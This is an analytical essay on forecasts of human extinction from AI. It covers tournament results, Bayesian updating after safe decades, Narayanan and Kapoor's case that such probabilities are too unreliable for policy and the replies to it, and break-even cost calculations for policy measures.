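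Hinton was partly right about the technology, as he now counts around a hundred federally approved AI systems for reading scans, but he was wrong about what hospitals would do with them. A forecast of extinction also requires judging both what AI will be able to do and how people and institutions will respond.

Predictions that AI would stall or fall short have also fared badly. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to forecast AI's advance in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called that forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. AI has since solved hundreds of mathematical problems, and Schmidt's forecast proved more accurate than Marcus's dismissal. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores its author's predictions that AI wouldn't manage ten feats by the end of the year. One feat was to play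 Pokémon, or a similarly difficult video game, as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special training. By August the author considered that prediction falsified, because one Claude model had finished *Pokémon Red* in May and another had finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June, in about 50 hours.

Anyone can make either side of the AI risk debate look foolish by collecting only its failed predictions. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that the doomers' predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception". The passage doesn't list the predictions, so readers can't check this claim. Mock's more specific complaint, that these forecasters treated politics as predictable, is worth testing, but a reviewer would need every dated prediction that a group made over some period, including correct and forgotten ones.

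We also can't judge current predictions by the accuracy of older ones. Good's error shows that clever people can be badly wrong about superintelligence, which is a reason for humility about anyone's dates. But he made his forecast decades before anything like today's systems existed, and the AI researchers who now say 2042 have far more evidence.

### Does accuracy go with concern?

The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between how accurate participants in the 2022 tournament were and how worried they were about long-term risks. It sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' forecasts for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The tournament was partly designed to look for this kind of pattern, because if the most accurate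 forecasters had also been the least worried, that would have been a good reason to prefer low estimates of extinction risk.

The test could have missed a modest relationship. With 169 participants, a correlation has to be about 0.15 or more to stand out from chance. Accuracy on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise makes any true correlation look smaller. Most of the questions also weren't about AI, and someone who is good at predicting the price of hydrogen may have no special insight into existential risk from AI.

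More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. The institute can then check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction.

### What ten safe years would show

Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade covers the period to September 2036. If a reader gives equal weight to two forecasters, one who puts the chance of extinction at 10% per decade and one who puts it at 0.01%, and the decade passes without extinction, the weight on the first forecaster should fall from 50% to about 47%.

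Let *w* be the weight on the first forecaster, *a* that forecaster's probability, and *b* the other's. By Bayes' rule, the new weight is

*w*′ = *w*(1 − *a*) / (*w*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *b*)).

With *w* = 0.5, *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.0001, this is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.49995), or about 47%. Ten years of safety lower the reader's trust in the worried forecaster by less than three percentage points, and the reader's estimate of the risk over the next decade falls only from 5.0% to 4.7%.

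The change is small because both forecasters expected survival, the first with 90% probability and the second with 99.99%. More extreme forecasts are easier to test, as the table shows. In each row, the reader starts with even odds between that forecaster and the one who said 0.01%.

| Forecaster's chance of extinction per decade | Weight after 10 safe years | Weight after 30 safe years |
|---|---|---|
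| 1% | 49.8% | 49.3% |
| 10% | 47.4% | 42.2% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 0.1% |

At 10% per decade, it would take about two centuries of safety to bring the weight down to 10%.

Some current forecasts will lose credibility faster if nothing happens. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70%, provided that there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If humanity survives three years with neither, a reader who started at even odds should give Williams's forecast a weight of 23%. If governments do regulate AI, the condition fails and nobody can score the forecast. The same source reports an estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researcher. The interview cited gives no deadline for this estimate, so no number of safe years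 would formally count as a miss.

Humanity's survival so far is even weaker evidence about the forecasts' accuracy, because few people expected an early disaster. The tournament's AI experts gave only a 0.02% chance of extinction by 2030. The four safe years since 2022 are consistent with that forecast, so sceptics can't fairly use them against the experts. The no-change rule that beat individual forecasters in the tournament also has a perfect record on human extinction, but it would keep that record until an extinction occurred.

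Philosophers disagree about whether people can treat their own survival as evidence, since they could never observe the alternative. The answer hardly matters for a forecast of 10% per decade, because even counting survival fully as evidence would barely change the weight given to that forecast.

### Underestimating progress

Suppose a sceptic gives a 20% chance that AI will far surpass humans by 2100 and a 2% chance that such an AI would kill everyone, which puts the chance of extinction from AI by then at 0.4%. After seeing the results in mathematics, they raise the first number to 80%. Their total then rises to 1.6%, and to keep it at 0.4% they would have to justify cutting the second number to 0.5%. They can no longer rely on slow progress, so their case depends more on reasons why very capable AI would be safe.

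A concerned forecaster who multiplied 80% by 25% to get a total of 20% seems right about the first number. But a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is no evidence that the second number should be 25% rather than 2%. To judge the second number, a reviewer would have to look at how capable systems behave and how well people can control them, so the summer's breaches are more relevant than any test score.

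The pace of AI progress also matters more to some sceptics than to others. Sceptics in the two-month debate already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in most fields by 2100, so faster progress on tests weakens their case less. Members of the expert panel put more weight on speed. Their median forecasts for 2100 were 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. If those were the only two possibilities, raising the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 75% would double the overall forecast, from 4% to 8%. That is a big change for a policymaker, but it is small compared with the roughly 170-fold gap between the two sides in the debate.

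The results give the AI experts a better track record on AI than the superforecasters, which weakens one common reason for preferring the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk. If a reviewer first weights the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% equally, then favours the experts by 3 to 1 because of these results, the weighted average rises from 1.7% to 2.3%. Even this increase assumes that skill at predicting AI's progress carries over to predicting whether AI will kill people, and the tournament showed no sign of such a link.

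## Deciding whether the numbers should guide policy

A government that accepts a pooled estimate such as 2.3% still has to decide whether to let the estimate affect what it funds or forbids. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that it shouldn't. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they say they think governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, and they recommend forecasting milestones in AI progress.

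### What could back up a probability

An insurer can justify a price by pointing to past accidents among similar drivers. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have tried using the extinctions of other species, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far wouldn't help either. As titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the count would probably imply a very low risk, but only from today's technology.

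A tested model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Physicists can also estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. There is no equivalent tested model of AI catastrophe. Some models estimate when human-level AI will arrive, based on the assumption that it needs about as much computation as a brain, but they don't cover loss of control.

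That leaves judgement, and forecasters' judgements vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't show whose judgement to trust, because nobody could detect from it a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters. F always gives an event's true probability, and G does the same but never goes below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would need to make about a trillion forecasts before F had a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score, or about 100 million with another common scoring rule.

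That conclusion is too strong, because most of the noise comes from giving F and G different questions, nearly all of them about events that aren't rare. If both answer the same questions, about 80,000 questions are enough with the Brier score, or about 800 if every event has a true probability below 1%. A simpler check uses 300 unrelated events. If someone gives each a 1% chance and none happens, they were probably exaggerating, because correct forecasts would produce that result only 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). But nobody can find 300 events that resemble extinction from AI, so the lack of past cases also prevents anyone from measuring forecasters' skill.

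### What they have added since

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor add that it is also uncertain whether a given policy would raise or lower the risk. Limiting who can build powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power in a few companies, and they argue that it might make a catastrophe more likely.

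The essay also calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. The asteroid YR4 was such a risk. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that anyone can separate speculative risks from other risks. The label does help in deciding whether to wait for more research. But if governments had needed to decide whether to deflect YR4 before those measurements, they would have had to treat the 2% like any other 2% chance.

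In May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argued that a measure needs an especially strong justification if it acts on harm nobody has demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for that harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be.

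Narayanan and Kapoor republished the original essay in autumn 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider today's estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024, but they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. Narayanan also advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which he considers extremely valuable.

### How well the replies work

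Katja Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that governments can't avoid guessing, because a decision to rush a technology or regulate it already assumes something about the benefits and harms. She thinks that without a trustworthy model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. For example, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes how California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill. He and several members of Congress objected that it addressed future harms that nobody had observed. But the veto also relied on a guess that evidence of serious harm would arrive in time to act on it.

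Grace's reply shows that ignoring the forecasts isn't neutral, but not that they are accurate enough to use. She says there is little reason to think they are highly reliable, and she would often prefer that people respond to them by urgently doing more careful analysis, instead of acting on the exact numbers.

Ezra Karger makes a more modest case for the numbers in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He says that people in policy debates assume the risk is large enough to matter but rarely state their starting point. If they can see what experts and superforecasters think, they can explain why their own figure is higher or lower. He compares this to surveys of economists' inflation forecasts, which go back to the 1960s. The comparison works for tracking opinion, but inflation forecasts, unlike forecasts of existential risk, can be scored as soon as the official figures come out. Karger also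 accepts that policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" without an explanation. His argument is that the numbers help discussion, which they could do even if they were all badly wrong.

Numbers can also mislead people in public discussion. *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) points out that most probabilities people encounter, such as rain forecasts, come from a well-understood procedure. People may therefore assume that an AI researcher's 20% estimate of existential risk comes from one too. A client told by a financial adviser that their portfolio had a 0.05% chance of going bust would be angry to learn that the adviser had guessed.

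*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a Metaculus product manager's response to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay, adds that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can see who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and this is true for forecasts of progress. But a good record on progress doesn't show whose extinction forecast to trust, since forecasters' accuracy in the 2022 tournament had no clear link with how concerned they were about AI risk.

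The most effective reply is that refusing to give a number doesn't make the risk zero. Aryeh Englander made this point in a reader comment at the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. The essay says that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Englander asks how anyone can be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate. This reply doesn't make the forecasts more reliable, but it counters the argument that governments shouldn't restrict AI because the numbers are unreliable.

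Narayanan and Kapoor examine why forecasts might be too high, but not why they might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. This principle is their best defence, and many people would accept it, but it doesn't apply to measures that restrict nobody, such as funding research.

### A break-even calculation

Another reader of the 2024 essay pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a measure would change the risk, which p(doom) doesn't measure. Suppose everyone expects engineers to deflect an approaching asteroid. The forecast chance of an impact is then close to zero, but cancelling the mission because of that forecast would be disastrous. AI forecasts have the same problem because they usually account for the precautions the forecaster expects people to take.

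If a measure costs *C*, cuts the risk by a fraction *e* of its size and protects something worth *V*, it breaks even when the risk is

*p*\* = *C* / (*eV*).

Suppose a measure costs $100 billion and cuts the risk by one hundredth, for example from 3% to 2.97%. It protects 8 billion people, whose lives we value at $1 million each, or $8,000 trillion in total. These inputs are invented. The measure breaks even at a risk of $100 billion / (0.01 × $8,000 trillion), or 0.125%.

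At the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, the measure prevents an expected loss of $304 billion, about three times its cost. At the AI experts' 3%, it prevents $2.4 trillion. The measure is worth buying under either forecast, so the eightfold gap between them doesn't affect this decision. At a risk of 0.01%, the measure prevents only $8 billion and isn't worth buying.

The result depends just as much on how well the measure works. The table holds the cost and the value of a life constant.

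| Cut in the risk, as a share of its size | Break-even risk | Worth it at 0.01%? | At 0.38%? | At 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0125% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 0.125% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1% | 1.25% | No | No | Yes |
| 0.01% | 12.5% | No | No | No |

The effectiveness is also a guess, and nobody can check it against past attempts to prevent an AI catastrophe. The measure might even raise the risk. If there is a 60% chance that it cuts the risk by one hundredth and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount, the expected cut is 0.2% of the risk. The break-even risk then rises to 0.625%, and the measure is no longer worth its cost at the superforecasters' median.

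The break-even point also depends on who pays and whose lives are counted. A country of 340 million people that paid the full $100 billion and counted only its own citizens would break even at about 2.9%.

A policymaker would therefore learn more from forecasts of the risk with and without a particular measure. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI forecasting systems. These systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but researchers don't yet know how far that skill extends to unusual ones.

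### Policies that suit most of the range

Disagreement about the risk matters more for some proposals than for others. The Los Angeles Times describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban the development of superintelligent AI until a federal regulator sets safety rules. It also describes new California laws that set up a system for independent checks on AI and a register of auditors. If AI turned out to be safe, the ban would presumably cost far more than the California laws. If a sweeping measure cost $10 trillion in lost benefits and cut the risk by a tenth, it would break even at a risk of 1.25%, so it would be worthwhile at 3% but not at 0.38%.

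Some people think a low risk is enough to justify even a pause. *Cutting AI Safety down to size* considers a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe more than enough reason to seek one, and says that differences above that level generally don't affect what to do. On this view, arguing about whether the risk is 10% or 40% would be wasted effort. The summit attendees' median of 25% would justify a pause, but the superforecasters' 0.38% would not.

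Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that are useful whatever the risk turns out to be. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute lists early warning systems, whistleblower protections, compulsory incident reporting and more technical expertise in government, among others. It separates these from policies such as encouraging open releases of AI models, which would spread power more widely but might make a superintelligence harder to control. *Radical Optionality* similarly argues for building governments' capacity to handle a broad range of scenarios. Incident reports would also provide evidence about how AI systems behave, which could narrow the range of forecasts.

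These are sensible places to start, and someone who puts the risk at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 20% could both support them. But asking whether a policy helps even if the risk is negligible tests it at only one end of the range. Englander pointed out that policies should also make sense if the risk is high. Whistleblower protections would easily pass the first test, but someone who puts the risk at 20% could reasonably consider them far too little. Agreement on such policies therefore doesn't settle whether governments should do more.

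The same arithmetic gives a much firmer answer for pandemics. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026) accepts this kind of reasoning for biological risks but rejects it for existential risk from AI. It cites a 2019 report, convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, which warned of a pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people. The report put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. At $2 each, preparation for 8 billion people would cost $16 billion a year. If a life is again assumed to be worth $1 million and preparation halved a death toll of 50 million, it would be worth the money even if such a pandemic came only once every 1,600 years. The 1918 influenza killed tens of millions of people about a century ago, so such pandemics very probably come more often than that.

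### When the stakes can justify anything

Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief worthwhile, because the reward is infinite. Replacing infinity with a very large number has much the same effect. If the earlier $100 billion measure also protected 10 quadrillion future people, each valued at the same $1 million, it would break even at a risk of one in a billion. Even the 0.01% forecast would then justify spending up to $10,000 trillion on the measure, many times what the world produces in a year.

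With stakes that high, the calculation could support opposite policies. One official could use it to argue for slowing AI down and another for helping the safest company move faster, as long as each claimed a tiny reduction in risk.

High enough stakes can also justify building transformative AI despite a risk of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers an imaginary planner acting for all humanity. If there is a limit on how much people can gain from greater wealth, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might prefer not to build transformative AI if some risk remained. Without that limit, the benefits of extreme abundance can outweigh the expected loss from extinction.

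The objection that huge stakes overwhelm a tiny probability is much weaker against forecasts of around 1%. Many people insure against less likely events, and the original break-even example counted only people alive today. The problem at that level is that nobody can show whether 1% is closer to the truth than 0.01%. An analyst should therefore calculate the threshold with and without future generations, and compare the measure with other uses of the same money. If the measure passes only when future people count or when its assumed effectiveness is at the top of the plausible range, the analyst should tell the policymaker.
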